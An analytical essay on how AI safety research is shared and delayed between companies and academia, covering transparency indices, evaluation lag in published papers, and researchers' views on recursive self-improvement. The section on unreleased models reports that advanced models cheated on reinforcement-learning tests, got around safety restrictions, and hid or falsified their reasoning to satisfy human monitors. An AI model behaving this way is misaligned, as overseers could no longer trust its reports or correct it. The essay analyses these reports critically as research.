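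The engineer's finding may well reach none of these outlets. If her team repairs the chatbot before launch, the company may think there is nothing left to disclose. That is fine for its own patients, but a rival whose chatbot has the same fault learns nothing, and neither does the doctoral student who might have worked out why the fault occurs.

### From open papers to closed reports

Companies used to publish much more freely. In the 2010s, the freedom to publish helped them recruit academics, and OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 that they would strongly encourage their researchers to share papers, blog posts and code. But in its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its traditional publishing, while research on safety, policy and standards would become more important to share.

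In 2020, Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Google was investing in the technology at the time. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Gebru wrote with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others, discussed the models' environmental impact and the biases they absorb from their training text. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, said that the paper was submitted with too little time for internal review and ignored research on how to reduce the problems it described. Gebru asked for an explanation and said she would otherwise arrange to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but she says that it fired her. The paper appeared at a conference in March 2021.

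Referees often make complaints like Dean's about missing research, but they have no product to protect and can't end an author's employment. Google's researchers could not tell whether their reviewers were defending scientific standards or the company, and this uncertainty alone could make someone choose a safer topic.

In March 2023 OpenAI published a long technical report on GPT-4, then the leading model, without disclosing its size, design, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. The report also included a system card describing harmful answers that testers had obtained from an earlier version of the model. At that point, then, OpenAI was still roughly following its 2018 plan to withhold details of how its models were built but share safety findings.

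The changes reported at Google DeepMind in 2025 are more worrying in this respect. Current and former researchers told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had added layers of internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some of them also said it had become harder to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their rivals. DeepMind said its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A rule against unflattering comparisons would go further than an embargo, which only delays findings. It would remove a whole class of safety findings, since many of them show that a developer's own model does something badly.

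Conference papers provide some evidence of a wider change. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the acknowledgements in nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They suspect that companies were moving to preprints and their own websites, where errors are less likely to lead to a formal correction or retraction. The evidence for this is thin, since the drop was only two percentage points over two years and the pandemic disrupted conferences in the same period. However, the GPT-4 report is a good example of the shift they describe.

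### What the Transparency Index counts

The best-known measure of corporate disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can use to build many products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 cover what went into a company's flagship model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and how the company released it, and 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model and whether the company reports incidents. A company gets a point for each adequate disclosure. The score therefore measures openness rather than safety, so a company that candidly described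 a dangerous model would score well.

Wan and colleagues report that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much companies changed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, explains that the 2025 edition added new questions and made several old ones harder. It also added four companies, all of which scored 32 or less. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

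Companies also became less willing to report on their own practices. In 2024, 74% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, but in 2025 only 30% did. Wan and colleagues had to compile the reports on Anthropic and Mistral themselves, and may have missed information that an employee would have included.

However, some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's total score fell from 60 to 31. Harder questions probably don't explain all of that drop, since Amazon's score fell by only two points. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, so transparency probably did decline at several of them, but by much less than 18 points on average.

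The individual answers are more useful than the total for anyone following a safety finding. Twelve of the 13 companies tested their model's capabilities before release and published the results with it. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) did the same for its risks. Only IBM gave outsiders what they needed to repeat the risk tests, and only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on whether their safeguards worked. These figures describe models from 2025, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The count of four would leave out a company that published its risk tests some weeks after release.

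### Reasons for withholding, and the critics' reply

Companies withhold information partly to protect their lead over competitors. This reason is clear for training methods, because a full description could save a rival months of work. It applies less to the engineer's finding about spelling mistakes, but it still applies. A company that has just fixed its chatbot would prefer its rivals to keep the fault, even though fixing it would help the rivals' patients.

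Companies also withhold details to prevent misuse. A detailed account of how testers got a model to explain how to make a weapon would also show readers how to do it, so companies have good reason not to publish it in full. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is withholding details because they are dangerous or because they are embarrassing.

Companies also fear lawsuits. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over its training data. Wan and colleagues point out that cases like this discourage companies from describing their data at all, and they think the same fear helps explain why companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities. Capability scores attract customers, while a published risk assessment could help an injured customer show that the company knew about the danger.

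Wan and colleagues reply that disclosure is largely a choice, because companies under similar pressures behave very differently. IBM answered every question about what went into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney answered none. They also note that eight companies described how they prevent theft of their models. Two of the eight, Anthropic and Google, cite security as a reason not to answer other questions. Wan and colleagues think answers at this level of detail reduce security little, if at all.

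The comparison with IBM is weaker than it looks, because IBM sells mainly to businesses, which like documentation. It also had fewer frontier secrets to lose, since it estimated that the model it was scored on cost about $10 million to build. Anthropic and OpenAI are a better comparison. They compete with each other at the frontier and face the same courts, yet both published risk tests at release when Google and Meta did not, so competition and legal risk can't fully explain why Google and Meta didn't publish. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to fix many of the gaps, and suggest that governments consider requiring some disclosures. That seems reasonable for risk tests, because a company that publishes bad news voluntarily is at a disadvantage until its competitors have to do the same.

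### Who reads whom

Publishing a finding achieves little if the other community doesn't read it. Citation counts, a rough test of this, show only small echo chamber effects among companies, although some researchers worry that industry papers mostly cite other industry papers.

In their abstract, Gnewuch and Ruas describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular. Industry-funded papers gave other industry-funded papers a share of their references about two percentage points above the average for papers of every funding type, or one extra reference in a list of fifty. Papers with public or charitable funding, and unfunded papers, exceeded the average by more when citing their own kind, which is hard to reconcile with the "greater insularity" in the paper's full title. In their discussion, Gnewuch and Ruas call the degree of insularity "moderate", but "slight" would be more accurate.

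They also report that industry-funded papers cite slightly newer work. Their references were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 5.03 years in unfunded papers. The difference of about three months is too small to show that companies neglect older research.

The difference in readership is much larger. The median industry-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. But funding only weakly predicts any one paper's citations. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations and concluded that funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations. The usual method is to square the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

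These categories describe who funded a paper, not who wrote it. A paper by a professor with a Google grant counts as industry-funded. A paper by Google's own scientists may well count as unfunded, because researchers seldom list their salaries as funding in the acknowledgements.

Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, sorted papers by the authors' employers instead, which fits the question better. They measured "excess self-citation" in 17,783 papers on language processing from three conferences between 2000 and 2022. This measure compares how often a sector's papers cite that sector with how often papers in general cite it. Without that comparison, academics would seem to look inward merely because they write most of the papers. Companies showed more excess self-citation than universities, but Zhao and colleagues present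 this as a curve on a chart and don't give the size of the difference in their discussion, so it is unclear whether the difference is large enough to matter.

Their other results suggest that the two sides read each other a good deal. In academic, company and mixed papers alike, more than half of the citations were to academic work. The two sectors also came to write about more similar methods, tools and datasets, especially after 2018, when both adopted the same kind of language model. Papers that drew more evenly on both sectors and on mixed teams tended to resemble the other sector's work more closely, but the effect is tiny. An increase in evenness of one standard deviation was associated with a rise of about 0.006 in similarity scores, which ranged from 0.46 to 0.81.

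Published company research is thus not isolated from academic research. But both datasets end in 2022, before GPT-4 and the reported changes at DeepMind, and nobody can cite a finding that a company never released. If companies publish their harmless results and withhold the rest, academics could miss the results that matter most for safety even while citations between the sectors look normal.

### Why the literature has more attacks than defences

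Security research illustrates how selective publication can mislead readers. Attack papers show how to make an AI system misbehave or leak private data, and defence papers show how to prevent it. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among the works cited in 16 major reviews of the field, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

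Zhang also reports an average of 2.15 attacks per defence across another set of 21 surveys. This figure covers only 15 of them, and averaging ratios gives extra weight to the most lopsided surveys. Adding up the papers in all 21 gives about 1.6 attacks per defence. The ratio also depends on which surveys are included. The most extreme one cited 34 attacks for every defence, but it was about a type of attack, and surveys of a particular defence cited more defences than attacks.

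There is no natural ratio of attacks to defences to compare these numbers with, since one good defence may stop a hundred attacks, and Zhang doesn't claim that the two should be equal. But attacks outnumbered defences by 2.1 to 1 at security conferences and by only 1.12 to 1 at AI conferences, so each research community's customs seem to have some influence on what gets published.

This is partly because attacks are easier to publish than defenses. Researchers can publish an attack after breaking one version of one model once, but to publish a defense they have to show that it works against many attacks, including ones designed to get around it, without making the model slower or less useful. A university team can often develop an attack in a laboratory, whereas building a defense may involve rebuilding a product that millions of people use, which only the company that owns it can do.

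The company then has little reason to publish what it built, because attackers would study the description and competitors would copy it. In model extraction, for example, an attacker copies a model by sending it many questions. Zhang quotes researchers who reviewed work on this attack and were "not aware of industry defense solutions" to several kinds of threat. Companies may have had no defences against these threats, or they may have had good ones and not disclosed them. The Transparency Index makes the second possibility more plausible, since eight companies listed the safeguards they had built into their models but only three published evidence that the safeguards worked.

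Nobody outside the companies knows how many unpublished defences exist, and Zhang doesn't try to estimate the number. An academic who relies on the literature may therefore think that commercial systems are easier to attack than they are. A company engineer could make the opposite mistake and trust an unpublished defence too much. Researchers often break published defences soon after they appear, and a defence that outsiders have never seen may have survived only because few people have tried to break it.

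### Models that never leave the company

If a company doesn't release a model, it has no launch to publish a system card for, and outsiders can't test the model. The public has to rely on what the company volunteers and what its employees tell reporters. This became a pressing problem in November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in the Axios exclusive *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* what more than two dozen unnamed sources had told her about unreleased models.

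The sources said both companies had models far more powerful than anything they had released, and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public. Many employees no longer believed this was possible. Some wanted future frontier models to be used only inside the company that built them, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

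Both companies make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. Mills's sources also said that more capable models had become better at cheating on such tests, including by getting around safety restrictions. Researchers had also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version that would satisfy human monitors.

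These are the findings that academic safety researchers would most like to examine, but a news article is a poor source for them. Mills doesn't name the models, explain how the tests were designed or say how often the deception occurred. A model that conceals its reasoning in one test out of three is a very different problem from one that does so in one out of a million. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so "many employees" could be a small fraction of the staff.

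The companies' own accounts were less alarming than the anonymous ones, but they did not deny the main points. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Its head of alignment, the research area that tries to make models do what people intend, had already written publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

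Anthropic is right about internal models. Keeping a model inside the company stops criminals from using it through a public service, but doesn't stop the model from evading its developers' control. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, researchers warn that even testing and using such systems internally carries risks.

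Outsiders hear about unreleased models when the models do something impressive. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that is more than 150 years old, and that an OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, but the proof doesn't show whether the model cheats on tests or misleads its monitors. The public can therefore learn a lot about an unreleased model's abilities but very little about its behavior.

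One option under discussion is to let outsiders use the most powerful models only through narrower products for business, science or mathematics. Outsiders could test these products, but one limited to mathematics might never show the behaviour that alarmed the employees. Some American politicians would rather question the employees. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, as saying that the public deserved to hear from them directly. If they testified, Congress could ask which models they meant, what the tests involved and how often the models had failed.

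## How academic evaluations fall behind the newest models

Outsiders can test the models that companies release, but by the time academic results appear, those companies have often released better ones. Researchers also often test a cheaper model than the best one available, and leave out details that readers need to interpret the results.

### From a test to a headline

Suppose the doctoral student with the medical chatbot starts work in January 2025. She has little money and far less computing power than a company, so she chooses a free chatbot. By June, doctors have graded its answers and she submits a paper. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) takes 180 days as a typical wait between submission and publication, so her paper appears in December. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) estimates that developers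 replace a model family every six to nine months, so the chatbot's maker has probably replaced the model at least once since she chose it.

The result is even more out of date by the time other people cite it. If another team starts a systematic review of medical chatbots that December, the review may well include her paper. Such reviews take an average of 67.3 weeks from registration to publication, according to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, so this one would come out in spring 2027. A doctor who reads it would learn about a model the student chose more than two years earlier.

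Journalists work faster than academics but may leave out details. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study in which GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, fails at diagnosis when tested without tools, web search or extended reasoning. The researchers write in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and that weekend a newspaper reports that "AI" fails at it.

Some researchers acknowledge the delay between testing and publication. *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams* tested models as they stood in late November and early December 2023. It lists slow publication among its limitations and notes that Anthropic had since released several new versions of Claude.

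### The publication elicitation gap

In AI research, "elicitation" means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it tools or better instructions. Gringras and Salahshoor define the "publication elicitation gap" as the difference between the AI systems a paper tested and the systems a reasonable reader would take it to describe. They divide this gap into three parts.

Temporal lag means researchers tested an older model when a better one was already available. Tier lag means they tested a cheaper member of a model family, such as GPT-4o mini, when they could have used a more capable one, such as GPT-4o. Gringras and Salahshoor count this as tier lag only if the company released the two models within 90 days of each other. Configuration underspecification means researchers didn't report their settings, such as whether the model could search the web or reason at length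 before answering.

If nine independent choices each preserved 90% of a model's performance, the model would retain 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor apply this reasoning to SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, and estimate that nine downgrades would reduce the score to 9.9%. The estimate is only an illustration, because they had direct measurements for just three of the nine steps, and each of those also involved switching to an older model. In practice, a good choice of one setting can also make up for a bad choice of another.

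### A common scale for models

To measure how far behind a tested model is, researchers need to compare models that may never have taken the same tests. Gringras and Salahshoor use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single score per model. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. In simplified form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

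score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from the results of many models on many benchmarks. The scale has two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between models mean anything, and Epoch AI describes single values as "meaningless by themselves".

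On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 150 would score 73% and a model with an ECI of 140 would score 50%. On a much easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 100 and the same α, they would score 99% and 98%. A paper that tested a model ten points behind the frontier could therefore be badly out of date or almost exactly right, depending on how hard the task was.

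### How far behind the papers are

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for language-model papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read the titles and abstracts. It identified 18,574 papers that evaluated a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, education, programming and scientific reasoning.

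Among the 12,668 papers where a comparison was possible, the most capable model tested was a median of 10.45 ECI points behind the most capable one publicly available at the time. That gap is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. About one paper in six tested the frontier model.

The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models academics used improved at about two-thirds of the frontier's pace. The gap did not grow steadily. Its median was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024, and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. The gap was probably small in 2024 because many researchers had moved to GPT-4 before much better models came out. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from early 2026.

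Dividing the gap by the frontier's rate of improvement gives a rough estimate of the delay. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since spring 2024. At that rate, a gap of 10.45 points amounts to 0.70 years (10.45 ÷ 15), or roughly eight months. The slower rate of 12.5 points a year gives ten months. Gringras and Salahshoor also report a calendar-based measure of the delay, with a median of 10.3 months.

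This conversion is rough. The frontier advances in jumps, and ECI points measure capability rather than age, so a cheap model released last week can be eight months "behind". The scale also depends on statistical choices. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions likewise determine the size of the intervals. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it has patchier data on smaller models, which are often the ones academics test. A general score can also hide strengths in one subject. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a general ECI of 155 may perform on mathematics like a typical model with an ECI of 160.

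### How much depends on guessed dates

The size of the gap depends on when the researchers ran their tests, but only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave a date. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or when the model came out if that was later. The table shows how the median gap changes with this assumption and other choices.

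| Papers and assumptions | Median gap (ECI points) | Months, at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All papers, testing 180 days before publication | 10.45 | 8 |
| All papers, testing on the day of publication | 14.84 | 12 |
| All papers, testing 365 days before publication | 3.83 | 3 |
| Only papers that state the test date | 3.52 | 3 |
| Unspecified "ChatGPT" taken as the best model it then offered | 2.21 | 2 |
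| Journal articles only | 12.63 | 10 |
| Preprints only | 2.91 | 2 |

The 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score have a median gap about a third of the headline figure. Researchers who record the date may be more careful and choose newer models. The assumed dates for the other papers may also be wrong. The 180 days cover the wait between submission and publication, but researchers run their tests before they submit, sometimes by months. For journal articles, the assumed date is therefore probably too late, so the tested model is compared with frontier models that the researchers could not have used. For preprints, which skip that wait, the assumed date is probably too early, which makes the gap look smaller. Some of the large difference between journals and preprints in the table is therefore probably an artefact of the assumed dates.

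Many authors also write only "ChatGPT", without naming the model. Gringras and Salahshoor treat this as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. They checked 189 such papers whose full text named the model, and found that the actual model was more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo in 119 and equivalent in the other 70. Assuming the best model that ChatGPT offered at the time would overstate the capability of the models tested, since many researchers use the free version. Excluding all papers that don't specify the ChatGPT model gives 7.49 points, which is probably the fairest of these figures, though it still relies on assumed dates.

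The audit's figure for tier lag is weaker. Among 4,014 papers that tested a model with a more capable sibling, the median difference was 12.63 points. But for 2,588 of these papers, the two models are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are listed in the data as released 90 days apart. By OpenAI's own date for GPT-4, the gap was 91 days, just over the 90-day limit, and correcting this reduces the median to 8.54 points. The audit also included only papers in which the sibling had a higher score, so the result could not have been negative.

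Two people also coded a sample of papers by hand, and they agreed on a paper's main model less often than planned. The study's protocol required stopping at that point, but Gringras and Salahshoor continued and disclosed that they had. They later repeated the analysis with different definitions of the main model, and the median gap stayed between 10.45 and 14.01 points.

### Missing settings and claims about "AI"

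The audit's evidence on reporting is more convincing than the rest, and it doesn't depend on guessed dates. Of 524 full texts that evaluated a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. In abstracts, the figure was 2.2%. Only 5.6% of the relevant full texts reported whether the model could use tools, while 71.9% described how the researchers wrote their prompts. Just 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied. Of the 30 studies reviewed in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, 18 gave either the model's version or the date of access.

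Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, rather than about the models tested. They used 231 papers coded by people to correct for general conclusions that DeepSeek's classification had missed. The odds of a general conclusion rose by 23% with each year of publication. Some of those conclusions may be justified, because the audit puts a study of ten leading models in the same category as a study of one cheap chatbot.

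Far fewer papers had all the problems. In fields where Gringras and Salahshoor expected a comparison with human performance, 8.9% of papers tested a model at least 12 points behind, did not adequately elicit its abilities or report how they did so, and drew a general conclusion without comparing the model with people. The share rose to 36.8% when it included every paper that had the first two problems and either drew a general conclusion or lacked a human comparison.

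### Older models in medical trials

Medicine is a useful field to examine closely because its researchers agree on which studies provide the strongest evidence. Bin Tareaf and colleagues collected 11,628 records on language models, published between January 2023 and June 2026, from PubMed, the main database of medical research. They measured the time from the release of the newest model named in a study's title or abstract to the study's publication. The average rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in mid-2026.

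Some of that increase was inevitable, because a model that its developer no longer updates gets three months older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter. It actually grew by 0.329, so the move to newer models offset about 56% of the expected ageing (1 − 0.329 ÷ 0.753).

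Randomised trials, in which researchers assign participants to groups by chance, used the oldest models of any kind of experiment. The median trial that named a model tested one released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. A doctor who follows the usual advice to trust trials more than preprints will therefore learn about older models.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials are out of date because of which models researchers choose, not how long trials take. About 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still being updated, trials were no further behind than other study designs.

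This conclusion doesn't follow, because when a study names GPT-4, Bin Tareaf and colleagues measure the delay from the latest version of GPT-4 available at publication, whichever version the researchers used. A team that tested the original GPT-4 in early 2023 and published two years later would appear nearly up to date, so the comparison hides the delays it is supposed to detect. It also includes only 22 trials. Researchers who chose ChatGPT for a trial in early 2023 were using a current model, but it was discontinued while they worked.

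The exact figures also call for caution. As Gringras and Salahshoor do by default, Bin Tareaf and colleagues classify an unspecified "ChatGPT" as the discontinued GPT-3.5, even if the study was done years later. Their list of release dates stops at the end of 2025, which makes some studies from 2026 look older than they were. They also measure to publication rather than to testing, so their 18 months can't be compared directly with the eight months above. But the difference between 21 months and three is large, and a patient who relies on a medical chatbot would want the trials to test something like the one they use.

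### Do outdated results make people underrate the risks?

Suppose researchers test a cheap model without tools and report that language models cannot find security holes in software. A hospital manager who reads the abstract may underestimate the risk and put off strengthening the hospital's defences, even though a newer model with the right tools, which the study did not test, can already find the holes.

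Reports of failure go out of date sooner than reports of success. A leading model from 2026 will almost certainly pass an exam that a 2023 model passed, but it may also pass one that the 2023 model failed. Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers with negative conclusions tested more outdated models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference. Academics therefore don't seem to be picking weak models to make AI look bad.

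This lag may not reduce safety awareness much. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that findings about older models can still be true. They didn't rerun any of the studies on newer models, so their work doesn't show how many conclusions would change. The student's finding about spelling mistakes, for example, might apply to every model since. Outdated results can also make people overestimate a risk if the company has already fixed the fault.

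Cheap models can also be the right ones to test. If many patients use a free chatbot, a study of that chatbot is better evidence of the harm they face today than a study of an expensive model they will never use. The same study would be poor evidence of whether the most capable AI could help someone build a weapon. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to compare the models tested in papers with the best reasonably priced model as well as the frontier, but they lacked past prices and didn't make the first comparison. Their main figure therefore counts a sensible choice of a popular model as a shortfall.

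Neither study is specifically about dangerous capabilities such as hacking or helping to make weapons. The nearest field that Gringras and Salahshoor report separately may be scientific reasoning, where the median gap was 3.09 points, compared with 12.63 in education. Academic research on dangerous capabilities may therefore not be as far behind as research on tutoring.

Most importantly, neither study shows that anyone was misled. Gringras and Salahshoor say they didn't measure how readers interpret the papers or trace any chain of citations. People who work on AI will probably notice that a paper is about an old model, but doctors and politicians' advisers, who depend most on abstracts, are less likely to. Outdated papers probably lead some of them to underrate AI, but showing this would require asking them what they believe before and after reading. Mistaken forecasts of AI progress are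 more direct evidence that people underrate AI, though they don't show that outdated papers are the cause.

### A checklist for authors

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to make these problems visible. Medical journals already have similar guidelines, such as CONSORT-AI for clinical trials, but none is designed for the most common kind of study, in which researchers try an existing model on a practical task. Authors who use the 13-item checklist would identify the model and when they tested it, explain why they chose that member of the model family, report the settings and number of runs, and check that their conclusions match the evidence.

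Journals would reject a paper without review if it omitted any of three core items: the exact version of the model, whether reasoning was on, and the kind of model the conclusions are about, such as frontier models or widely deployed ones. Reporting all three takes about two sentences. For example, a team testing a cheap model in 2026 could write, "We tested gpt-5.4-mini with reasoning turned off. Our conclusions concern low-cost models and may not apply to the most capable ones."

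The date of testing is among the 13 items but not the three core ones, which is odd because so much of the audit depends on guessed dates. A separate specification of the checklist has a different rejection rule, based on the version and the date, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't yet reconciled the two. Journals would do better to require the date as well, since reporting it takes authors almost no effort and readers otherwise can't tell what else was available at the time.

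A checklist also needs someone to enforce it. CONSORT-AI already requires trial reports to specify the version of an algorithm, yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues could identify the version in only half of the trials that named a model. They searched only titles and abstracts, so the full papers may include more detail. Ko and colleagues, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, checked 159 medical papers in leading journals. They found that 97% reported the model's version, but only 51% reported the date and 6% reported whether the model had web access. Leading journals can evidently get authors to name a version, but authors still often omit the less familiar details.

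Better reporting would show readers how old a result is, but it would not get newer models tested. To support that testing, Gringras and Salahshoor want research funders to pay for access to frontier models. They warn that otherwise only a few well-funded laboratories with close ties to industry may be able to test those models thoroughly.

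## How each community judges the most extreme risks

People who test last year's AI models have good reason to disagree with those training next year's about where AI is heading. They disagree sharply over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Some researchers think this could leave humanity extinct or permanently powerless, perhaps within a decade, while others consider it science fiction.

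In the mid-1960s, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Whether an explosion would follow depends on whether AI systems get better at research faster than the remaining research gets harder.

Suppose a company needs 12 months to double the capability of its AI. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years (12 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 54 months). If each takes 20% more time, because the easy discoveries have already been made, ten doublings take about 26 years. Nobody knows which of these invented cases is closer to the truth, and a shortage of chips could slow down either.

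### Twenty-five interviews about self-improving AI

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers about this possibility in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine worked or studied at universities, and five were at other companies or non-profits.

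Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other AI risk. In 17 interviews, people worried that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Six people feared that whoever automated research first would pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

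Most of the researchers described the same progression, in which AI first helps people write code, then takes over parts of a research project, and eventually runs whole projects by itself. Researchers at frontier companies mostly thought the path was clear, while the academics were more divided and several expected major obstacles. One doctoral student argued that language models couldn't produce the rare idea that changes a field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. Yet the same student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within one or two years.

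Sixteen people gave technical reasons in their interviews to doubt explosive growth, such as limits on computing power or data. At least two of them must have worked at a frontier company, because the interviewees included only nine academics and five people from other organisations.

The two groups differed more clearly in how their workplaces treated extreme risks than in their opinions of them. Every participant at a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed recursive self-improvement. One was impressed that the company's leaders brought up the dangers themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. In contrast, a doctoral student said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another doubted that most AI researchers think about it. A professor said that scepticism is part of academic culture, where people who don't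 criticise seem not to know enough.

One interviewee, a company researcher, also said that academics avoid the topic because they might lose funding. Losing funding would be the most serious of the penalties, but none of the academics whom Field and colleagues quote gives this as a reason.

Some individuals don't fit the pattern. The professor who described academic scepticism saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. The company researcher who praised his leaders' openness thought AI would speed up research gradually, as it already does, and disliked the "all or nothing" view in which somebody one day gets self-improvement to work. A regional divide may also lie behind the professional one, and Silicon Valley, rather than universities, may be the exception. A professor in China said Chinese companies mostly wanted to make money from applications and that people there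 thought an intelligence explosion was far off. Interviewees reported similar doubts in Germany and Britain.

The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven accepted. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Nearly everyone they interviewed, including the academics, therefore already had some interest in the subject. The sample probably understates how far the views of a typical academic differ from those of a typical frontier company.

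Field was also the only person who sorted the interviews into themes, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. Claude classified the answers for the charts that compare the groups, including the chart of how seriously each group ranked the risk. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies whose staff the study covers. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which trains safety researchers, funded the study.

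Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 people expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research models for internal use, but according to the results section, it was half of the 20 who gave a clear answer. The interviews are much better evidence of how people reason than of how many hold each view.

People who agreed that the risk was urgent were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. Even supporters doubted that anyone could define such a limit precisely or check that companies respected it. Five people said they would prefer transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its own research. Most academics in the study took the danger seriously enough to discuss it for an hour, but only company staff said such discussions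 were routine where they worked.

### What larger surveys show

If the divide in the interviews held across the whole field, a survey should find company researchers much more worried than academics. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). He asked 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he contacted, how far they agreed with statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

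| Average agreement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Academics | Company staff | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
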